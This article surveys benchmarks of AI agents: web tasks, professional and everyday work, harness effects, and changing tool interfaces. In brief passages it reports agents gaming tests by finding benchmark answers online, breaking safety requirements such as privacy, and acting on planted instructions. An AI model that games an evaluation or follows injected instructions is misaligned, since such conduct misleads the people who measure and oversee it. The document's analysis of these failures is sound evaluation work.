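All of these scores are from September or earlier, and they probably understate what the best agents can do now, because the current models are newer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, lists computer use among the improvements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and better vision should help an agent that works from screenshots. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, but it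 was still in limited release on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

Brockman's remark about speed is harder to assess. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks on Mind2Web, a web benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares it with an older model rather than a person, and part of the gain may come from the harness, which OpenAI updated at the same time.

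### Why live websites give different results

Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues released in 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human graders judged that OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, succeeded on about 61% of them. Several other agents succeeded on about 30%, although developers had reported success rates of up to 90% on WebVoyager, an older live-site test.

Part of the explanation was that WebVoyager's tasks were easy. A simple agent that Xue and colleagues built around Google searches completed about half of them. Finding a recipe's cooking time may take little more than a good search query, whereas a task with filters, dates and a form requires the agent to operate the site.

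The graders are another source of error. Aghzal and colleagues read 50 runs themselves and agreed with their automatic judge on 43. A judge that is too lenient can raise the scores of a whole group of agents even if none of them has improved.

Well-known websites also appear in models' training data. A model may go straight to a shop's returns page because it learned the location in training, which helps until the shop moves the page. WebArena's copies of websites have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its tasks, or discussions of them, during training.

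Live sites also present obstacles that a copy on the tester's own machine doesn't have. Many require an account, and many try to block automated visitors. If testers keep such sites in the benchmark, an agent can fail a task it could have done with access, but leaving them out makes the benchmark easier than the web that users want help with. Live sites also change, so two agents tested a month apart may not have faced the same task, which is why Zambrano and colleagues chose WebArena over Online-Mind2Web.

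### Where web agents go wrong

A success rate alone doesn't show why an agent failed. It may have misunderstood the task, made a bad plan, clicked the wrong thing or given up after a setback. In a study published in March 2026, Aghzal and colleagues tried to separate these causes on 104 live-site tasks from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark. One task was to find the GameStop nearest to a given zip code, look up its hours and set it as the home store.

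They divided the work into three layers:

- High-level planning, in which the model breaks the task into subgoals, such as "filter by price"
- Low-level execution, in which it turns each subgoal into clicks and typing
- Replanning, in which it gets one chance to revise the plan after a subgoal fails

The tests covered three small models from 2025: gpt-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents received the page as text, without screenshots.

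For each task, the team also compared the models' plans with one based on steps that human experts had marked as essential. The plans gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary English left out only 4.2% of the human steps. They were too detailed, however, averaging 5.5 subgoals against 3.0 in the human plans, and 29.4% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human version. Some of the extra detail was guesswork, as when a plan for finding a winter coat on sale included setting a clearance filter before the model had seen whether the shop had one.

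The plans improved when the model wrote them in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that states the conditions and effects of each step. The share of unmatched steps fell to 15.4%, and the agent needed 8.9 actions per task instead of 11.9.

To isolate execution, Aghzal and colleagues gave the models the human plans. With these plans, gpt-5-nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. Most of the failures should have disappeared if planning had been the main problem, so they conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

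In gpt-5-nano's runs, 34.2% of actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. Roughly one action in six took place outside the website it was supposed to use. In 10.4% of failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. Some errors were misreadings. For example, an agent asked to filter job listings for the safety department clicked a button labeled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices.

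Replanning helped gpt-5-nano substantially but Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. gpt-5-nano improved even though its revised plans looked less like the human ones, probably because it had by then seen the website and could plan around what was there. But the agent also got more time on the task, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a better plan from that of another try.

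In the formal notation, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5% after replanning. This increase may partly result from the instructions rather than from worse plans. If the model decided to keep its original plan, it was supposed to list only the remaining steps, so any step the agent had already completed would count as missing.

The study has other limits. With 104 tasks, the gap between gpt-5-nano and Haiku 4.5 is only seven or eight tasks, and gpt-5-nano also judged all three models, including itself. Some human plans may no longer work, because a live site may have changed since the experts marked the steps. Some apparent execution failures could therefore be due to outdated plans or wrong verdicts. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a failure rate above 60%.

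The finding may not hold for today's best agents. GPT-6 Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that locating the right button has become much easier for leading models, at least from screenshots. The main bottleneck may therefore have changed, but no one appears to have repeated the three-layer test with a leading model from late 2026.

### Does the form of the plan matter?

Zambrano and colleagues (May 2026) tested agents with a separate planner on the 158 WebArena tasks that no model had solved. The planner was a model that saw the task and a screenshot of the first page and wrote one plan. A second model, the executor, then had up to 30 actions to carry it out. The plan was written as a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, a short narrative or pseudocode (an informal imitation of a computer program). GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 VL each served as planner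 and as executor, in every combination.

Each combination of planning model, plan format and executing model got five attempts at every task. The best combination, with GPT-4.1-mini planning in numbered lists and Gemini executing, solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once. It succeeded in 47% of its attempts at those tasks, so its overall success rate was about 5%. Across all combinations, agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once.

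Planning probably helped, but Zambrano and colleagues go too far in crediting it for every one of these successes because agents without a planner had failed all 25 times. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task will fail 25 times in a row about 60% of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 195 attempts, the number per task that all the planning setups had between them. Luck alone doesn't explain the results, though. An agent with a 2% chance would rarely solve the same task twice in five attempts, and most of the planning agents did that or better on the tasks they solved. A fair test would have given the agents without a planner as many new attempts as the planning agents had.

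The evidence on the form of the plan is weaker. When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, success rates across the four forms ranged from 4.4% to 5.1%, a difference of one task. The best form also varied between pairs of models.

The choice of executor mattered more. Averaging the published results over all the other choices gives these ranges for the share of tasks solved at least once:

| What changes | Lowest average | Highest average |
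|---|---|---|
| The model that executes the plan | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| The form of the plan | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| The model that writes the plan | 5.5% | 6.5% |

This fits Aghzal and colleagues' conclusion that execution limits these agents more than planning does. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best executor in the WebArena study and the worst in the live-site study. The two studies compared it with different models, and on the live sites it had only text to work from, so neither result settles how well it uses websites in general.

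Zambrano and colleagues also compared these fixed plans with an agent that writes a new plan at every step. They report that fixed plans gave more consistent results, because the replanning agents sometimes went in circles, lost track of their progress or marked a step as done too early. Gemini and Qwen were more consistent with all four forms of fixed plan. With GPT-4.1-mini, only the narrative plans were more consistent, while checklists and pseudocode were slightly less so.

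Shahnovsky and Dror found a similar split on WebArena. Their step-by-step agent stayed closer to the routes that people took, which the researchers had recorded for 794 tasks. An agent that planned the whole route in advance was more accurate at selecting the correct element on the page (89%).

WebArena's pages don't change between runs, so researchers can compare agents tested months apart. But a high score shows only that an agent can operate those particular pages. If a shop moved its checkout button or added a screen before payment, the agent might adapt at once or get stuck, and researchers couldn't tell which from its WebArena score. To find out, they would need experiments that alter the pages on purpose.

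## Scores across many kinds of work

How broad agents are depends on how good their work has to be. The best agents of late 2026 can make some progress in many fields, but their work would satisfy a professional in far fewer. On one test of professional projects, they earn about three-quarters of the available credit but finish fewer than half of the tasks.

### Projects from 55 fields

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed at work. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The team derived the fields from the US government's classification of occupations, after removing work that isn't mainly digital. One task is to lay out a circuit board from a schematic, and another is to work out legal fees from a billing register.

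Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference solution. Many tasks also have a condition the agent must meet to earn any credit. For example, a cutting path for a machine tool scores zero if it would cause a collision, however accurate it is otherwise.

In the published results, the best agents completed 38% of the 67 easiest public tasks and at most one of the 38 hardest. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest overall pass rate, 24.0%.

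A middle tier of 55 tasks, one for each field, comes closest to measuring breadth directly. GPT-5.5 completed 13 of them (24%) in ALE-Claw, a simple harness that the team wrote, and averaged 41% with partial credit. Its breadth is therefore 0.24 if only finished tasks count, and higher under any looser standard. But one task is a small sample of a whole profession, and an agent that is good at legal work could easily fail the only legal task it gets. Chojecki's rules for a valid battery require at least five tasks per family.

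Scores have risen since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from a company that helps fund the benchmark, had these results in November 2026:

| Model | Harness | Tasks completed | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 42.6% | 73.1% |

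This version has 122 tasks, and the first and last rows differ by only four of them. The rise from 24% also overstates the progress, because the tasks changed. On an earlier set of 147 tasks, which Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* preserves, Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. Both models scored higher on the new set, one by five points and the other by eight. Most of the remaining gain over GPT-5.5 is probably real.

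Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that benchmarks should focus on those fields instead of sampling the whole economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of new models, but it can't show how broad an agent's abilities are, because the omitted fields may be the ones where agents do badly.

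### Everyday tasks

Professional projects are hard for most people too, so agents that score low on them may still handle ordinary errands well. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested such errands in *ShellBench*. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by topic and used the groups to design 100 tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a bill. Most tasks come with a realistic clutter of emails, receipts and spreadsheets, typically 188 files, some out of date or contradictory. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety ones such as not revealing private information in a reply.

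The first version, from November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. A December revision extended this to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The average across all combinations of model and harness was 42.9%. GPT-6 Astra passed all three of its attempts on 48.8% of tasks, so a user could rely on it for about half of them.

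One task shows how much the pass criteria affect the score. The agent has to choose a restaurant that a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that establish the budget and timing. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event there that evening. In 846 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 828 times but passed only 220 times. Another 518 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name all the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

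The user asked for the sources, so leaving them out is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't mean that agents are bad at finding restaurants. Such omissions seem to be common. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures in the November version involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it.

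Agents also failed in ways that matter more. Among the attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11.2% broke at least one safety requirement.

GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, although it was also one of the models under test. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of 278 of its decisions on single requirements. The human graders overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. An attempt typically has to pass seven or eight requirements, so even a low rate of wrong passes can affect many attempts. If 6% of the individual passes were wrong and the errors were independent, about a third of the passing attempts with seven requirements would contain at least one wrong pass. The errors probably cluster in a few unclear requirements, which would make the true share smaller. Wrong fails also lower some scores, and the team did not check the grades of whole attempts.

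### Work judged by an employer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a stricter test by giving models its own work and grading the results by hand. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier trial by one Epoch researcher, AI failed every task.

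Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* covers the November 2026 round, which included newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

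This is the clearest case of coverage without depth, since a model can satisfy four-fifths of a marking scheme without producing a single piece of work that its employer would accept. The test is small, however, and covers a single organization whose staff set both the tasks and the standard. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, is more impressed in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), where he describes the model as general, often expert, and "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe than before because they are no longer just simple errors.

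### How much of the score belongs to the harness

A model that does well on many benchmarks may have had a different harness for each one. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined this in 21,730 runs with nine models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The nine benchmarks covered web use, programming, scientific research and customer service, and most came with a harness designed for their kind of task.

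The team also wrote a general-purpose harness and compared it with the specialized ones on two benchmarks. The specialized harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, and 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Good scores from specialized harnesses therefore show that a model can be the basis of many good agents, but not that any one of those agents can do many kinds of work.

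Models also suit some harnesses better than others. On the live-website benchmark Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. ShellBench has a similar pattern among recent models:

| Pass rate on ShellBench | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
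| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

Of these models, Fable 5.2 scores well ahead in Anthropic's Claude Code, but GPT-6 Astra scores highest in Pi.

Koc and colleagues compared the two influences across 18 models. Within one harness, the gap between the best and worst models was typically 47.9 points. For one model, the gap between its best and worst harnesses was typically 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the figures were 7.9 and 9.6. Part of this reversal is automatic, because models picked for their high scores will be close together. But a buyer usually chooses among leading models, and for that buyer the harness matters about as much as the model. (Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, which finished in the middle.)

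Sun and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model produced about three times as much variation as the choice of harness. But both teams compared well-developed harnesses, and a harness that discards something the model needs can lower scores far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive tasks in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which kept only the notes that the model chose to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The lower score came from the run with the higher effort setting. On its own, the 62.7% might have looked like a weakness in planning or learning, but the shortfall came mostly from the harness.

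Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, also affect scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but that result may be out of date. On ShellBench, 18 of 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest, while the other, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, the best result of any model, but ranked fourth when Koc and colleagues averaged all the settings.

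### A weak agent or a hard test

When an agent scores much lower on one benchmark than on another, it may be worse at that kind of work, or the benchmark may simply be harder. The best agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested solved about 70% of the problems in USACO, a set of competitive programming tasks, but fewer than 10% of those in SciCode, where the agent programs scientific algorithms. The difference could reflect a gap in scientific knowledge, but nobody adjusted the two sets to be equally difficult.

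The same problem affects comparisons within a single benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths and weaknesses. With partial credit, both scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that companies train their models more on programming-related tasks than on specialized professional work. But the tasks in the low-scoring fields may also just be harder, since two rival models both did poorly on them. There are few such tasks, too, with only two in education and information in version 1.1.

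Faults in a test can lower a score too. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks. Agents on one of the benchmarks were instructed not to guess, so some models withheld correct answers they had found. Other faults raise scores. An agent found the answers to a benchmark online eight times instead of doing the task, and the examples in one customer-service harness included real test questions.

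Comparing several models on the same test removes some of the difficulty problem, because they all face the same tasks. Snorkel AI also publishes the top results on other benchmarks, and three models appear together on three of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work) | 68.1% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| LibraryDesignBench (designing code for other agents to use) | 45.1% | 48.9% | 47.5% |
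| Senior SWE-bench (advanced software engineering) | 36.8% | 39.3% | 34.7% |

In the first column, GPT-6 Astra scores almost twice as high on science as on software engineering. Most of that difference probably comes from the tests, because Opus 5.5 has nearly the same pattern. Fable 5.1 scores close to the others on both software benchmarks but more than 20 points below them on the scientific one, so that gap comes from Fable 5.1 or the harness it ran in.

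### One general ability, and what it leaves out

Factor analysis is a statistical method that takes a table of every model's score on every test and finds tests on which the same models tend to do well. If the models that are good at mathematics are also good at programming, law and games, a single number for each model, called a general factor, will predict most of the table. Any remaining pattern, such as a group of models that do better than expected on programming but worse on images, becomes a smaller second factor.

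Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a closely related method in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The main pattern he found was general capability. The second separated models that were relatively good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind, hence the title. An older study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), gave a less unified picture. Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling.

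Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in a way that allows for their difficulty. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark together, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. With s = 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 27% on one of difficulty 170. Those two scores look like a strength and a weakness, but they come from the same ability.

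A real strength or weakness shows up as a score above or below the expected one. Epoch AI uses the game Earthborne Rangers as a benchmark and plots each model's result against the score that the index predicts. Models above their predicted scores play better than their general ability implies.

A model's scores on particular kinds of work usually differ only modestly from its overall index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Fable 5.1 an overall index of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 an overall index of 166, two points above Lee's figure, so a two-point gap between models means little. Astra's weakness in software engineering may be more consistent. In November, Kan and colleagues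 ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark but also judged it bad at software engineering.

Other departures are much larger. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have about the same overall index but finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Kimi 3.1 Pro narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but on ShellBench, with both at their highest effort setting, Kimi passed 43.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 64.3%. Kimi may be worse at everyday errands than at professional projects. The software could also account for part of the difference, because Kimi used its maker's own harness on Agents' Last Exam, and that harness was not among the five on ShellBench.

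A more serious limitation is that factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, while the claimed profile concerns weaknesses that agents share. If every agent were bad at recovering from a failed tool, all would score low on recovery tests, and the analysis would treat those tests as difficult. So models can share a large weakness even when the analysis finds a general factor. To detect such a weakness, researchers need a standard that isn't derived from the models' own scores.

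### Yardsticks from outside the models

One such yardstick is what each question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales for such things as logical reasoning, knowledge of different subjects and how unusual a question is. On the logical reasoning scale, questions that require none are at level 0 and the most demanding are at level 5 or above. A language model applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

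The researchers then tested 15 models and found, for each scale, the level at which a model's chance of success fell to 50%. These levels form the model's ability profile. A model might handle level 4 in knowledge but only level 2 in reasoning, and this would remain true even if a benchmark contained mostly easy reasoning questions. The profiles also helped predict whether a model would answer new questions correctly. The method depends on a language model rating the questions sensibly. Because the questions are separate from each other, the profiles describe models, not agents working through a long task. The scales also don't cover interface drift or recovery.

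*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) instead compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
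| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 was very uneven by this measure, with full marks in two abilities and zero in storing memories. The scores describe the model rather than an agent. A harness can give a model a file for its notes, which partly makes up for being unable to store anything new, but Hendrycks and colleagues say such workarounds hide the weakness. "Retrieving" here means recalling what the model has already learned without making things up, so the score is weak evidence of whether an agent can find a document on the web. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and its low score on vision in particular is a poor guide to current models. The total depends on weighting all ten abilities equally.

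### Failures that recur

A weakness is also more credible when it turns up in many unrelated tests. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on 19 benchmarks. They listed more than 60 kinds of failure that the papers described and sorted them into six groups:

- calling the wrong tool, or the right one with wrong or invented details
- making plans that don't satisfy all the requirements together
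- getting worse as a task grows longer
- coordinating badly with other agents
- taking unsafe actions, by mistake or because of planted instructions
- benchmark scores that don't measure what they are supposed to

The last group is faults in the tests, some of them large. In one study in the review, a programming agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to 4% after researchers removed solutions that had leaked into the task and solutions that had passed only because the checks were weak.

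Albayaydh and colleagues also found that agents often failed whole tasks even when they made most of their individual tool calls correctly or met most of a plan's requirements. Agents' Last Exam later showed a similar gap between partial credit and completed tasks. Small risks of failure compound across separate requirements just as they do across dependent steps, which explains some of the gap. Albayaydh and colleagues found the most convincing progress in short, well-specified work, such as choosing a single tool, completing brief web tasks and making narrow changes to code.

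Many of the review's figures, including a 0.6% success rate at planning trips with many constraints, come from GPT-4 and other old models, so the review is better evidence that these failures used to recur than that they still do. The groups also partly reflect what Albayaydh and colleagues searched for. They looked for papers on tool use, web and computer use, planning, long tasks with several agents, and safety, and most of the groups match those topics. They did not search for retrieval or self-revision, so the absence of those groups does not show that agents are good at either.

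## Experiments that change the tool interface

To measure how a change of tools affects performance, researchers run the same model on the same task with the original tools and again with altered ones, and attribute the difference in score to the alteration. The harness, the scoring and the correct result must stay the same. In one such test, three leading models from early 2026 lost between 5% and 14% of their scores after five rounds of changes. Renaming fields had almost no effect, even on a small model, while adding a tool that resembled an existing one lowered scores more.

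Most of these agents start each run with no memory of the earlier tools, so a lower score means only that the altered interface is harder to use. An agent has something to unlearn only if it retains habits from training, saved instructions or the like from the old interface. A few of the experiments also test this case.

### One tool before and after

Suppose a railway offers agents a tool for finding trains, and its developers make three changes.

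| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_tickets | get_tickets |
| Description | Finds trains between two stations on a given day. | Finds trains between two stations on a given day. Example: from = "Beijing", to = "Shanghai". |
| Fields | from, to, date | departure_station, arrival_station, date |
| Similar tools on the list | None | search_tickets: Finds tickets for a trip between two cities. |

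The fields have new names, but the example in the description still uses the old ones. If the model copies the example, the tool rejects the call and the software can report the error. If the model instead calls search_tickets and gets a list of coaches, the call is valid, so no error message appears.

### Small models and invented changes

In October 2026, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested these three kinds of change on 300 tasks from DICE-Bench and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In DICE-Bench, the details the model needs are scattered through a conversation among several people, while BFCL uses single requests. The team changed BFCL more heavily, adding three similar tools to each task instead of one.

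The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. With all the changes in place, it solved 71.7% of the DICE tasks, down from about 76%. On BFCL it solved 58.0%. Of the 84 BFCL tasks it failed after the changes, it had solved 45 before. It failed the other 39 both times, so its original BFCL score was at most 80.5%.

The team then made each kind of change separately on DICE-Bench:

| Change | Original tools | Altered tools | Net loss |
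|---|---|---|---|
| Old examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 tasks |
| Renamed or reordered fields | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 tasks |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 tasks |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 tasks |

The score with the original tools varied by three tasks from run to run, so the first two losses, both measured under interface drift, could be noise. The added tool accounts for nearly all of the total loss.

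However, each of these DICE tasks originally offered only one tool, so adding a second made the model choose between tools for the first time. Another tool might hardly affect an agent that already has 25. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the loss to confusion between similar tools, but most of the errors were invalid or incomplete calls. These accounted for 20 of the 22 DICE tasks that the model newly failed in the main run (the other two had a wrong value) and all 45 new failures on BFCL. The model often left out the tool's name altogether, so it was failing to choose a tool properly rather than choosing the wrong one.

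The results may not apply to stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, itself small and old, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on BFCL, a loss of five tasks. Scoring errors can also be as large as the effects. An open Mistral model seemed to improve from 74.0% to 77.7% after the changes, mostly because the scoring program had rejected correct answers with slightly different formatting.

The changes were also invented, so the team compared them with 11 entries in the change records of two software companies, Notion and Stripe. Six matched the changes to descriptions and fields, three resembled the addition of a similar tool, and two were larger reorganizations that the experiment did not cover. Such changes do happen, but 11 entries are too few to show how common each kind is.

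### Leading models on altered tool servers

Liu and colleagues tested stronger models in July 2026 and gave them more to do. Each of their 201 tasks comes with 26 tools on average and takes about four tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 edited the code of 123 tool servers over several rounds, making one kind of change per round. DeepSeek-Chat tested whether the tools still worked and graded the agents' results from 1 to 10.

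| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 |

The first three models started with almost equal scores, but Opus 4.6 lost about 5% of its score, while the other two lost about 14%. Qwen3.5-9B's score didn't drop, probably because it was already failing most of the tasks.

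Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. This agrees with the result on DICE-Bench. But rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points, whereas description changes barely mattered in the smaller study. The Beijing–Shanghai train task suggests why. With the original tools, the agent searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. With the added note about station codes, it looked up the codes first, searched only one pair of stations, and scored 5. Unlike a leftover example, the note gave the agent a reason to change its method.

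The comparison may, however, be biased toward the original tools, because Liu and colleagues generated the tasks from those tools and kept only tasks solvable with them. Agents may therefore do worse with any other version, even if it is no harder to use.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents on real software, running 86 tasks on current tool servers and on 50 older versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, and both Claude models showed a similar drop. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that changes to tools harm agents, but a poor fit between the tasks and the older tools is a more likely explanation. If updates made tools harder to use, agents should have done better on the older versions.

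### A toolset that evolves through six versions

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, dealt with part of this problem by checking that every task has a working solution in every version of the toolset. They built the benchmark, released in October, in four stages:

1. They created simulated services in 42 areas, such as booking artists for events. Each service has a database and working tools.
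2. They wrote 1,588 tasks and ran a correct series of tool calls for each. During a test, a language model plays the user, as in τ-bench.
3. They produced six successive versions of the toolset by renaming tools, splitting one into several or merging several into one. Old tools sometimes stay beside the new ones and sometimes disappear, but everything that the original tools could do remains possible. Some descriptions become incomplete or out of date.
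4. For each task and version, a program finds the shortest and cheapest series of calls.

The last stage lets the benchmark measure whether agents miss improvements to the tools. If one version merges the artist search, the availability check and the booking into a single tool but keeps the three old ones, an agent can still succeed by calling those three. The efficiency score is the fewest calls that could complete the task divided by the number the agent made, so this agent scores one-third. A failed task scores zero.

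These were some of the results on the test tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Needed tools it retrieved | Retrieved tools that were needed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3% | 90.4% | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 87.5% | 19.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3% | 79.0% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 81.1% | 20.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 20.5% |

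The agents found most of the tools they needed but also retrieved many others. The figures for GPT-5.5 in Codex imply that it retrieves about 18 tools for a task that needs four. Some of the extra tools may have been usable, since the benchmark counts a tool as needed only if it lies on the best route. The harness also mattered, because GPT-5.5 completed over ten percentage points more of the tasks in Codex than in another harness.

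The tasks may be hard with any version of the tools, so the 42% completion rate alone does not measure the effect of changing them. In a more informative test, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, became more successful and efficient when the researchers removed tools from unrelated areas, and improved again when they left only the relevant tools from the current version. Also giving it the correct order of calls made no further difference. So part of the difficulty was picking current, efficient tools from a cluttered list, and most of the rest was using them correctly rather than planning the order of calls.

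The pass rule is lenient about extra changes to the database. An agent must make all the required changes, but one that books the right artist and a second artist by mistake would still pass. The comparison also leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live tool servers whose data change over time. The strongest agents solved about half of the tasks, and accuracy fell from 39% on tasks with the shortest chains of tool calls to 13% on those with the longest. These scores combine every source of difficulty, so they show that live tools are hard to use but do not isolate the effect of a changed interface.

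### Habits from training

A model's weights can also encode an old interface. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in July by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simple map searches and calculations. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates records of successful runs, with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the tasks itself and earns a reward for correct answers in the right format.

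After training, they changed the tools in several ways:

- replacing meaningful names with random codes such as "Tool_2A3D"
- keeping a familiar name but adding a description that forbids using the tool
- having a tool reply that it is obsolete and name its replacement
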